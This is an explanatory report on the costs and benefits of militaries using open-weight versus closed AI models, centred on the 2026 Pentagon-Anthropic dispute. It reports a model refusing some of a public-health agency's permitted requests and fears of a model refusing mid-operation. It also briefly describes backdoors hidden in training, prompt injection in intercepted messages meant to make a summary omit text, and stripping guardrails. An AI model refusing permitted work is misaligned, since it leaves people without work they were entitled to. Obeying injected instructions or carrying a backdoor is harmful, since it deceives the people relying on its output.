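# Costs and benefits of using open-weight AI models in national militaries

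## What an open-weight model is and how a military can obtain one

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply, such as an answer, a translation or a summary. Its weights are numbers, set by training on many examples, that determine what it produces from a given input, according to a report on open models by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for download, usually without the training data. Developers of closed models keep the weights to themselves, so others can use those models only on the developer's terms.

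Defence ministries have begun to use both open-weight and closed models. The US Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War, launched its staff portal, GenAI.mil, in December 2025 with a closed model from Google. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said in May 2026 that it had also signed up open-source providers for its classified networks, which he called "a new effort here".

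The weights are an ordinary computer file, though sometimes a very large one. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights according to its model card, *Kimi K3*. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which fits on one hard drive. The expensive part is the specialised chips that must hold the weights in memory while the model runs.

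### Running and fine-tuning

To run a model, software splits the input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a long series of multiplications with the weights. The result is a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. This process, called inference, does not change the weights, so the model retains nothing from the text it processes, although someone can store that text in a log. Inference also requires no contact with the developer, so a military can run a model air-gapped, on computers with no connection to outside networks.

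Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. A military or its contractor starts from a published model, called the base model. To fine-tune a translation model, they might use a few thousand reports, each paired with a good translation. For each example, the software compares the model's translation with the good one and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. The result is a new file of weights that, in practice, belongs to whoever did the tuning.

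Adapting an existing model takes far less computing than training one from scratch. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments, collects the reported figures for two models with 70 billion weights each. Switzerland's Apertus, trained from scratch, took about 6 million hours of chip time. Singapore's SEA-LION team adapted Meta's Llama to the languages of Southeast Asia in about 76,000 hours. The comparison is rough because the chips were not all of the same type and published figures often cover only the final, successful run, but these differences are unlikely to account for a gap of nearly eighty to one.

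Some uses need no tuning. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds relevant documents in the user's files and gives them to the model along with the question, without changing the weights.

### Why open-weight is less than open-source

People often call open-weight models "open-source", but they can fall short of the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI in two ways. The Initiative, which approves open-source licences, requires developers to release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It also requires that anyone be allowed to use the system for any purpose without asking permission.

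An open-weight release usually leaves out the training data, so the holder can run and alter the model but cannot reconstruct how it came to behave as it does. This matters most to someone worried about a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour planted in training that appears only when a particular trigger is present. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), an effort to build a fully open search system, makes this its main objection to open weights. It argues that retraining a downloaded model until it passes every test does not establish that all backdoors are gone, so the weights alone may not give an organisation the control it wants.

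An open-weight model's licence may also restrict its use. Moonshot AI lets anyone download Kimi K3, but a company that sells access to models and takes in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months must sign a separate agreement before using it commercially. This requirement would not apply to a ministry running K3 for its own staff, but it might apply to a large contractor hosting it for the ministry. Willison credits Moonshot with consistently using "open weight" rather than "open source" in its own materials.

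Some developers attach an acceptable-use policy, which limits what the model may be used for. Meta's policy for Llama once excluded "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", as quoted in TechRadar's *Meta is letting the US military use its Llama AI model*. In 2024 Meta lifted that ban for US national security agencies and their contractors, Deccan Herald reported. Government agencies should write to the company if the licence or policy still forbids their plans, according to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*. An allied ministry would therefore have to find out whether the permission covers it. OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models in August 2025 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. A government can run them on air-gapped classified machines without negotiating a usage policy, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026).

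Licence terms like Meta's depend on users choosing to follow them. NTIA observes that use restrictions can be hard to enforce and that a developer cannot take back weights once people have copied them. A ministry that intends to comply still has to check what the licence allows.

### Four ways to get a language model

The quickest option is to use a closed model through the vendor's service. The government sends its text to the vendor's computers, pays for the amount processed and needs almost no hardware of its own. However, Lu and colleagues stress that the data leave the government's internal networks. GenAI.mil is a protected version of this arrangement. Since August 2026 it has offered ChatGPT and Grok alongside Google's Gemini, all cleared for sensitive but unclassified material, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*.

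The drawback is vendor dependence, meaning that one supplier's decision can remove or change a capability. A government can also force that decision. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals from using two models made by the American company Anthropic, which complied by switching both off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The US government lifted the order on 30 June but kept the option of reimposing it, and some European lawmakers spoke of a "kill switch", as Sobhan (2026) writes in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Anthropic's statement also mentions that the company keeps customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days to catch misuse.

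A military can also have a closed model installed on a classified network. After breaking with Anthropic over limits on military use, the Pentagon cleared eight other firms for networks that handle secret data. How much the vendor can see and do there depends on the contract. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI says it runs and updates the filters around the model, places its own security-cleared engineers with the government, and may end the contract if the government breaks the terms. Anthropic, by contrast, told a federal appeals court that once the Pentagon had deployed its models, it had no visibility, no technical means of interfering and no kill switch, as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). Both companies had reasons to present their access as they did, since OpenAI was reassuring a public worried about surveillance and Anthropic was fighting a claim that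 it might meddle in operations. A different buyer might also negotiate different terms.

With an open-weight model, the military or its contractor downloads the model's weights and runs them on machines of its choosing. According to NTIA, users can then customise the model in ways the developer never planned, the developer can no longer control or see what they do, and no data need go back to the developer. If a contractor hosts the model, the military becomes partly dependent on that firm, which sees the queries and knows how the system fits together, but the ministry can give the same weights to another firm. States have also started to choose open-weight models as the basis for national models outside the military. Ukraine chose Google's Gemma, and a Ukrainian contribution to a Tony Blair Institute report explains the choice by saying that sovereignty means "owning the adaptation layer".

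Training a model from scratch gives a state control over the data and every later step, but it requires thousands of chips (4,096 for Apertus) and engineers of a kind that few governments employ. The work includes dealing with hardware failures. For example, training of Meta's largest Llama 3 model was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, according to figures in Lu and colleagues, and more than half of the interruptions came from faults in the chips or their memory.

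| Way to obtain the model | Who holds the weights | Who can change or withdraw it | Who sees the queries | Who repairs faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model over the vendor's service | Vendor | Vendor, or the vendor's government | Vendor, within the contract's limits | Vendor |
| Closed model on a classified network | Vendor owns them; a copy runs on cleared servers | Vendor and military, as the contract divides it | Military; sometimes cleared vendor staff | Vendor |
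| Open-weight model run by the military or a contractor | Military or contractor, and anyone else who downloads them | Military; the developer cannot recall the file | Military, and the contractor if it hosts | Military or any contractor it hires |
| Model trained from scratch | Military or its national laboratory | Military | Military | Military or its national laboratory |

In practice, ministries combine these options. At the Pentagon, suppliers, deployment methods and security levels vary between workspaces, according to Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Lu and colleagues also describe a hybrid in which a government licenses a closed base model and does the final training inside a secure facility. None of the options in the table removes every foreign supplier. *Thomson* (2026), which describes adapting open-weight models for national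 use, acknowledges that the dependence on specialised chips remains.

### The claimed benefits and costs

Advocates of open weights in defence usually claim three benefits:

- Control: the military can run the model on its own infrastructure and retune it as conditions change, a point that CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* presses on the Pentagon.
- Inspection: anyone can examine and test the weights, whereas only the developer's own staff see the inner workings of a closed model, as Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues.
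- Independence from vendors: several firms can compete to maintain the same model, which CSIS likens to the Army's insistence on getting the technical data for its helicopters.

Critics name three costs:

- Adversaries have the file: every rival, China's army included, can download the same weights, and in a July 2026 statement Anthropic stressed that nobody can withdraw them after release.
- Weaker safeguards: the European think tank Centre for Future Generations warns that users can remove a model's guardrails with minimal effort, and safeguards here means everything that limits misuse, whether inside the model or around it in filters, logs and access rules.
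- Difficult tuning: *Thomson* reports that adapting open-weight models has historically bought skill in a narrow area at the price of skills lost elsewhere.

### A ministry with documents to translate

Suppose a mid-sized US ally wants a model to translate and summarise classified documents. Its defence ministry receives reports in English from allies, in the national language from its own units, and in an adversary's language from intercepts and captured papers. The ministry has more material than its linguists can read. Its secret network is air-gapped. The ministry employs a small team of capable engineers and can afford some servers, but no laboratory in the country has trained a large model.

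A ministry is likely to start with this task. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025), a paper first given at a NATO symposium, concludes that summarising and generating text are the abilities that apply most directly to military work. France's armed forces ministry already does something similar. According to the Singapore research school RSIS (2026), it runs GenIAI, a platform for translation and document synthesis, on its secure internal network, with more than 100,000 users and a preference for models from the French company Mistral.

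Translating documents with a model can go wrong in several ways. The model may refuse to translate a captured manual on explosives because its training marks the request as unsafe. An intercepted message may contain a prompt injection, hidden instructions meant to redirect the model, for instance to leave one paragraph out of the summary. The model can also drop a "not" from an order by mistake.

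The ministry first has to decide who must control the model, because each decision narrows the next. If a vendor's classified service is enough, the vendor does most of the later work. If the ministry decides to hold the weights itself, the machines it can buy and power limit the size of the model. Within that limit, it chooses a base model by its skill in the three languages, its country of origin and the chance that its developer will keep publishing new versions. The engineers check the downloaded file for tampering before moving it to the secret network. They then tune the model on the ministry's own reports and measure how often it mistranslates. From then on, they probably have to guard the tuned weights as closely as the reports. They also decide which refusals to train away and which filters, logs and access rules to build in their place. The adversary whose messages the ministry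 is translating can download the same base model and practise against it.

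## Deciding who must control the model

A ministry that uses a closed model depends on the developer to keep supplying the model on terms the ministry can accept. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over such terms. Anthropic sued in two courts, and the judges quoted both sides' emails and memos, so the public record is more detailed than for most disputes between a military and a supplier.

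### The dispute over Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. By the summer of 2025 the Pentagon had a version made for national security work, Claude Gov. It had also given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin sets out these undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets without a person deciding.

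In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing the military and its contractors "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put such a clause into every contract for AI services.

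That same month US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon used Claude partly through Palantir, a software company whose Maven platform supplies intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. An Anthropic executive contacted Palantir to ask whether Claude had played a part in the raid, a senior official told Axios (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). Anthropic called the question routine, but the Pentagon and Palantir took it as a possible threat to their access, according to Fortune (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later said on a podcast that he had imagined the software going down, or a refusal, during "the next fight like this one". He raised this with Hegseth, and the Pentagon's leaders realised they had no other supplier.

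On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. OpenAI signed its own contract with the Pentagon within hours.

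The US government uses supply-chain-risk designations in procurement to keep products that might allow spying or sabotage out of its systems. It had never applied one to an American company, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing for contractors, *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days.

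The 180 days ended on 2 September. According to Vincent, Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The work on Maven had moved months earlier, but it was not a simple swap because Palantir had built many of Maven's prompts and workflows with Claude, as Jeans and Stone of Reuters reported in March. For at least part of the changeover, the Pentagon relied on a supplier it had officially labelled a danger, a contradiction that Anthropic raised in court.

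### What each side feared

The Pentagon mainly argued that vendors should not control how it uses a model. Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" but that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the department. Michael's memorandum justifying the designation added the concern that Anthropic could alter Claude's guardrails and weights. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank friendly to the administration, Thayer (2026) likewise argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses leaves commanders uncertain whether a critical tool will work.

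Anthropic gave a different reason for each ban. On autonomous weapons, it argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes possible practices that existing law was not written to address. Amodei said the limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail and were "not second-guessing" the department's expertise in running operations. He also offered several times to help move the Pentagon to another vendor.

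Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its policy, which was purely a contractual limit. Claude Gov included a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. So the scenario Michael described, in which a guardrail cuts in mid-operation, could have happened only if Claude itself had refused a request because of its training. Claude has refused a government agency's requests in this way. In 2025 the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic and its partners worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggests that anyone at the agency thought the company had acted in bad faith.

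### What the courts decided

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and challenges under each go to a different court. Lin, in San Francisco, heard the challenge to the designation under section 3252, a defence procurement statute, and to Trump's and Hegseth's wider bans. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can hear challenges under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

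The first rulings were provisional. In March the California court blocked the government-wide ban while the case went on. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. Its three judges accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), but they gave more weight to the danger of judges managing how the department obtains AI during an active military conflict.

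On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for criticising it, and that the designation under section 3252 was arbitrary. She noted that Hegseth had proposed declaring Anthropic essential to national security only days before calling it a risk, and that the department kept negotiating a contract with the company afterwards. Lin struck down the punishment but wrote that the department was free to choose whatever AI vendor it liked.

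A week later, on 3 September, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The designation under the 2018 act was still in force, and on 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld it by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and making important operations fail.

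The two judgments differ more on the law than on the facts. The government had retreated from its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model, and Lin recorded its concession that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully see. Anthropic likewise told the Washington judges that it had no back door or kill switch. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions but thought them irrelevant under the 2018 act. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the act as aimed at deliberate subversion. She warned that any vendor replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's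 demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 act therefore still stood at the start of December, and the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do on them. Lin's ruling against the wider bans also stood, though the government was expected to appeal.

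### What open weights would have changed

As the majority pointed out, Anthropic could not alter the copy of Claude on the Pentagon's network, but it controlled what the next copy would be like. That matters to any ministry, whatever one thinks of the designation. A ministry that holds an open-weight model is better off in some respects and no better off in others.

Holding the weights protects a ministry from these losses:

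- **Withdrawal.** Nobody can switch off a copy that runs on the ministry's own machines. Anthropic never withdrew Claude from the Pentagon, so the fear in that case was about the future. Its foreign customers did lose two models in June, because of the US government's order.
- **Changed terms.** A developer can attach stricter conditions to its next release. Under a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0, the conditions on the copy a ministry already has stay the same, so the Pentagon would have had no usage clause to argue over.
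- **Unwanted updates.** The ministry decides when to replace a model and can keep the old one until the new one has passed its tests. The benefit depends on the closed alternative. Anthropic could not update a deployed Claude Gov remotely, whereas OpenAI's agreement leaves the company in charge of updating the filters around its model.
- **Waiting for the vendor to fix a refusal.** An agency in the CDC's position could have retrained the model itself or hired someone to do it.

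It does not protect a ministry from these:

- **Loss of chips.** The model still needs specialised hardware, which few countries make.
- **Loss of the cloud.** If the ministry rents its computers, the company that owns them, or that company's government, can end the arrangement.
- **Dependence on an integrator.** An integrator is the firm that builds a model into a working system. In March, after breaking with Anthropic, the Pentagon decided to make Palantir's Maven a "program of record", which eases its adoption across the services, according to Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026). A ministry that bought a similar platform with an open-weight model inside would control the model and still depend on the firm for everything around it.
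- **The end of new versions.** A developer can stop publishing its weights, and the ministry would be left to improve an ageing model.
- **Its own government.** Hegseth's order covered Anthropic's products whoever ran them. A similar order against the developer of an open-weight model might well oblige a military to delete a file that works perfectly.

The US dispute is therefore a weaker argument for open weights than it first appears, because the Pentagon chose to give up Claude. If a good enough open-weight model had been available, it would have spared the Pentagon the negotiation and the worry about the next raid. But staff might have had to accept a less capable model, since Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" while threatening the company.

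A US ally is in a different position because it can lose access to a model over a dispute it has no part in, and it has no equivalent of the Defense Production Act to use against an American company.

### Several closed vendors at once

The Pentagon drew a different lesson, and Michael's main remedy was to have several models available at once. "Never again will we be single-threaded with any one model," he said in May, as quoted in Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. In September he said relying on one model was a mistake regardless of the dispute, because that model could have fallen behind its rivals.

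The agreements of May 2026 put this into practice on classified networks. Most of the eight firms are large suppliers of closed models or cloud computing. The eight also include Nvidia, which makes chips and publishes open-weight models, and Reflection, an American start-up founded to build open-weight models. The Pentagon has therefore added open-weight developers to its pool of competing vendors, rather than treating open weights and competition as alternatives.

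On unclassified networks, the same approach has given GenAI.mil its three competing models. Michael said that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He had just spent six months defending the switch, so his account of how well it went deserves some skepticism. A US official with access to GenAI.mil was less positive. The official, who pays for Claude privately, told Vincent that work that takes four hours on government systems takes 20 minutes at home. The official also complained of being unable to connect other programs to the models on GenAI.mil, build agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) or use a model inside an inbox. Some users may not face the same limits, since the portal's task force was training sailors in Hawaii to build agents in July. These limits probably come from how the Pentagon has set up the portal,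 so adding a fourth vendor would not remove them. A downloaded model would not remove them either, unless the department also let its engineers connect it to other systems.

Using several vendors has advantages over holding weights. The military gets each company's newest model, and the companies do the maintenance. If one leaves or falls behind, the others are already cleared and installed. Clearance and installation are the slow part because, as Michael said in May, putting a model on a classified system takes far more than placing software on a public cloud.

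Having several suppliers helps only if they do not all fail for the same reason. The Pentagon's main closed vendors are all American, which hardly matters to the Pentagon, but one order from Washington could stop all of them from supplying an ally. An ally can reduce this risk by including a non-American supplier, as France does by preferring Mistral, or by keeping one open-weight model installed and tested as a reserve. The reserve may be cheaper, but keeping it current takes staff time, and nobody will know how good it is unless people use it.

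The Pentagon's approach also relies on its size. Vendors compete for its business and several have accepted its terms. A smaller ministry has less to offer, so a vendor may not think it worth placing cleared engineers and a copy of its best model inside that ministry's secret network.

Either remedy works better if engineers put a standard interface between the model and the rest of the system. They can then replace the model by changing a setting, without altering the search tools, logs or user screens. But staff write prompts to suit one model, and those prompts may work less well with another, which is probably why Palantir had so much to undo. A military that wants to be able to switch therefore also needs test cases for each important task, so that its staff can find out within days whether a replacement is good enough.

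### The case from upkeep

In 2024, two years before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, CSIS made a broader argument for open weights by comparing them to the technical data for military equipment. A military that buys a helicopter without its drawings, specifications and repair procedures has to go back to the manufacturer for repairs and upgrades, at the manufacturer's price and on its schedule. With that data, it can ask other firms to bid or do the work in its own depots, which is why the US Army now insists on getting the data for its helicopters. Similarly, CSIS argues, a military that has a model's weights can hire any competent contractor to host, tune and adapt the model, and can keep using it after the developer stops supporting it.

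The analogy holds for competition between maintainers but is weaker on what maintenance involves. Model weights don't wear out as a helicopter does, but they become outdated as new equipment gets new names, units adopt new abbreviations, and adversaries find new ways to trick the model. Contractors can deal with many of these changes by fine-tuning the model or giving it up-to-date documents with each question. However, they cannot easily give an old model the general ability of a new one, so a military that holds the weights may still end up with the ageing system that worried the D.C. Circuit. It can then tune the old model itself or move to another developer's release, options the Pentagon lacked with Claude.

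A helicopter's technical data also let someone else build replacement parts, but a contractor cannot rebuild a model from its weights without the training data. Having the weights is therefore closer to owning the helicopter, with permission to modify it, than to owning its drawings. To get the full benefit CSIS describes, a ministry would need a model whose developer also publishes the training data and code, and such models are rarer.

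### Vendors' limits as a check

All of this assumes that a military is better off when no supplier can limit what it does. Many people disagreed. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the ACLU, former service secretaries and retired senior officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity among those who filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. They did not all make the same argument, and opposing the designation does not imply endorsing Anthropic's limits.

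The argument for vendors' limits is that the law lags behind the technology. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) reports that the Pentagon can already collect large amounts of information about people, from social media posts to concealed-carry permits. The work of going through it all used to limit what officials could learn about any one person, but a language model can do much of that work. An "all lawful uses" clause allows anything that legislators have not yet prohibited. On this view, a company that refuses certain uses gives legislators time to update the law.

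A developer's limits on how its model is used can also warn a military about the model's weaknesses. Anthropic tested Claude and concluded that it was not reliable enough to run weapons without human control. A ministry that downloads an open-weight model has no contract with the developer and may get no warning beyond what the developer has published, so it has to find the model's weaknesses itself.

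The main objection to letting companies set limits is that voters can remove a government, and courts and legislatures can restrain it, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. Another company might set limits that the same critics would hate, such as refusing to support arms deliveries to a particular ally. The objection has some merit, and Amodei accepted part of it when he wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

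The events of 2026 also suggest that the check was weak. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or enforce its own policy. Its leverage came from being hard to replace, and the Pentagon replaced it for most purposes in about half a year. OpenAI and others still attach some conditions to their models, so the check has not disappeared, but a government that dislikes the conditions can look for a vendor with fewer or an open-weight model with none. Open weights would probably speed up a loss of leverage that competition between vendors had already begun. A country that wants lasting limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons will have to put them in its own law and give someone the power to inspect the systems. This is more urgent with an open-weight model, which has no vendor's policy to fall back on.

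### Which tasks need weights the state holds

The dispute suggests four questions that a ministry can ask about each task:

1. How long could the work stop? The Pentagon had strong reasons to hurry and still took more than six months to replace one vendor everywhere. If a task cannot wait that long, the ministry needs either a second supplier already in place or a model that nobody can withdraw.
2. Could the supplier or its government object to the task or to the customer? Autonomous weapons raise the first problem. Being a foreign ministry can be enough to raise the second.
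3. Must the vendor's staff be kept away from the queries? If so, the ministry needs a contract that excludes them or its own copy of the model.
4. Does the task need the best model available? If so, the ministry will usually want a closed one.

The first three questions can point towards holding the weights, and the fourth points away from it. The table roughly sorts common tasks for a ministry outside the United States, though some ministries could reasonably place some of them differently.

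| Task | What matters most | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting unclassified letters and briefings | Little harm if it stops for a while | Any closed vendor |
| Finding flaws in the ministry's own software | The best available model finds more of them | Closed vendors, with an open-weight model in reserve |
| Translating and summarising secret documents | Work cannot stop in a crisis; queries are secret | Weights the ministry holds |
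| Sorting sensor data for units that lose their network connection | The model has to run on the spot | Weights the ministry holds, or a closed model licensed for local use |
| Suggesting targets | Vendors may object; errors can kill people | Weights the ministry holds, after its own testing and under its own legal limits |

The mid-sized ally with documents to translate has a fairly clear case for controlling the model itself. Its backlog would grow fastest in a crisis, when six months without a tool would do the most harm. Anthropic did not rule out translation, so the vendor's policy is a minor worry. The vendor's government is a larger one, given the American order of June, which stood for 18 days. A vendor could in principle install a closed model on the ministry's secret network, but the ministry would then have to negotiate over updates, access and cleared staff from a weak position.

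The ministry might still give up too much quality by choosing an open-weight model. For translation, a model's skill in the ministry's three languages is likely to matter more than its general ability, and the ministry can measure that skill before it commits. If no open-weight model handles the adversary's language well, the ministry would do better to license a closed model for that language, accepting dependence on its supplier, and use an open-weight model for the other two.

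A military that runs an open-weight model on its secret network can still buy a closed service for unclassified work, such as summarising the foreign press. Its staff can then compare the two regularly, and they will notice if the open-weight model falls too far behind.

If the ministry hires a contractor to host and tune the model, it should take as much care over the contract as over the choice of weights. The contract should require the contractor to hand over the tuned weights, the code and the paired translations used for tuning. The translations may be the most valuable of these, since the ministry can reuse them to tune a different base model if the first developer stops publishing new ones.

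## Running the model on military hardware, and what it costs

A ministry that holds a model's weights also has to provide the computers to run it. It can put the model on a laptop or in a vehicle, on a server inside an air-gapped network, or in a national data centre. A bigger machine can run a more capable model and serve more people, but troops in the field can lose contact with it.

### Why armed forces want models that work offline

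Commercial AI services work only if the data centre is running and the user can reach it. FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) point out in *EdgeRunner 20B* that, in a war, an enemy can destroy or degrade the data centre or the connection to it. They work for EdgeRunner AI, an American company that sells models for offline military use, so they have a commercial interest in the argument, but it is hard to dispute. Secrecy rules are a separate obstacle, even in peacetime, because they bar staff from sending classified material over public networks.

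*Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) describes a typical case. An intelligence analyst has to compare an aerial image with exact details in technical manuals, some of them hundreds of pages long. A language model with a search program could find the right page quickly, but the most capable models run in the cloud, and images and manuals cannot leave the analyst's air-gapped network.

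A server inside headquarters solves the analyst's problem, since the text never leaves the building. A patrol whose radio link has failed cannot reach that server, so it needs a model on a machine it carries.

US forces in the Pacific have an extreme version of the connection problem. The headquarters in Hawaii is 9,000 miles from the command's second-largest data centre, says Bala Selvam, chief technical officer of Special Operations Command Pacific, in Defense One's *How a former Marine is rewriting the future of battlefield AI* (2026). Data for special operations troops may also go back to Tampa, Florida, before it reaches them. Selvam describes this as a race against China measured in milliseconds.

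For a language model, network delay matters less than Selvam's account suggests. Light in a fibre-optic cable covers 9,000 miles and back in about 0.15 seconds, whereas a model often takes ten seconds or more to write an answer. A question and its supporting documents are also only tens of kilobytes of text, which a poor link can carry, but video and images from sensors quickly fill a weak link. The stronger reason to run models locally is that a unit may have no link at all, or may not want to reveal its position by transmitting.

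Selvam and Amazon's cloud division, AWS, planned small computing clusters that would each support a battalion, instead of larger ones for divisions of 20,000 or more. The small clusters need less power, and the planners hope they are harder to target. AWS's Joshua Hobgood said the original plan assumed that most of the AI work would happen in the cloud, because troops would have a connection until fighting began. Over the following months, he and Selvam found that smaller models gave good enough results to do more of the work locally.

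The Marines are interested in something similar from a company called Ditto, which says its software can link devices over whatever connections a unit has (Tucker, 2026, *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running*). An Army official quoted in U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* said that storage and computing hardly limit AI at the strategic level, but "down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story".

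Many units will probably end up with both a large model for when they are connected and a small one for when they are not. Troops who work with the large model in garrison will learn what it gets right, and they may trust the small one just as much when the link fails. They would need to train with the small model regularly to know its limits.

### What forces have put into use

The best-documented offline system is EdgeRunner's. The company fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models, on 1.6 million records made from military documents and websites. It reports that the fine-tuned model matched GPT-5, then among the best closed models, on most of the company's own military tests. A user can select a document, ask a question about it and follow a link to the passage that supports the answer. EdgeRunner says its software runs on machines from local servers to mobile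 phones.

In November 2025 WIRED reported that the US military and its contractors were showing significant interest in OpenAI's open-weight models, according to *OpenAI’s Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025), a notice from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. In June 2026 *Wpuścili AI do tajnych danych armii. Ma działać nawet pod ostrzałem* (2026), from the Polish technology site Spider's Web, reported that AI from the company EdgeRunner had gained access to secret US military data. The access was apparently for Navy work at Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's category for systems that hold information up to Secret.

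On 18 August 2026, EdgeRunner and the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center announced EdgeRunner-Camo, a model tuned on Army data for air-gapped machines. IC News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate* reproduces the company's statement that the model "will be deployed", so soldiers were not yet using it. EdgeRunner calls the model open-weight, but its engineers handled controlled unclassified information (sensitive but not secret) while building it, so it is very unlikely that the public can download it. The label probably means that EdgeRunner started from an open-weight base model, which the company did not name.

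Other firms have offered equipment for the same market. Legion Intelligence showed a very small AI computer, Centurion III, at a special operations trade fair in 2026 (Military Embedded Systems, *Legion Intelligence unveils agentic AI platform and laptop-class edge system*, 2026). In October the weapons company Anduril and the chipmaker Qualcomm announced a line of laptops for buyers including government and the military (Harper, *Anduril expanding into laptop manufacturing in partnership with Qualcomm*, 2026).

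More people use the centrally run systems. The Army's AI center began prototyping CamoGPT in 2024, according to DefenseScoop, and by March 2025 the Army was publishing guidance on using it for planning, in *Enhancing Military Operational Effectiveness through the Integration of CAMO and NIPR GPT* (Pharathikoune, 2025). France's GenIAI also runs centrally. The French ministry prefers Mistral's models, but Mistral publishes the weights of only some of them, so this preference does not show whether GenIAI is an open-weight system. The version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil keeps the department's data in its own environment and does not use the data for training, according to Fortune (2026).

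| System | Where it runs | Model and weights | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| EdgeRunner 20B | Laptop, graphics card or local server | Tuned from gpt-oss-20b, whose weights are open | Tested by its maker in 2025; the company's AI gained access to secret data in June 2026 |
| EdgeRunner-Camo | Air-gapped machines | Described as open-weight; base model not named | Announced August 2026 |
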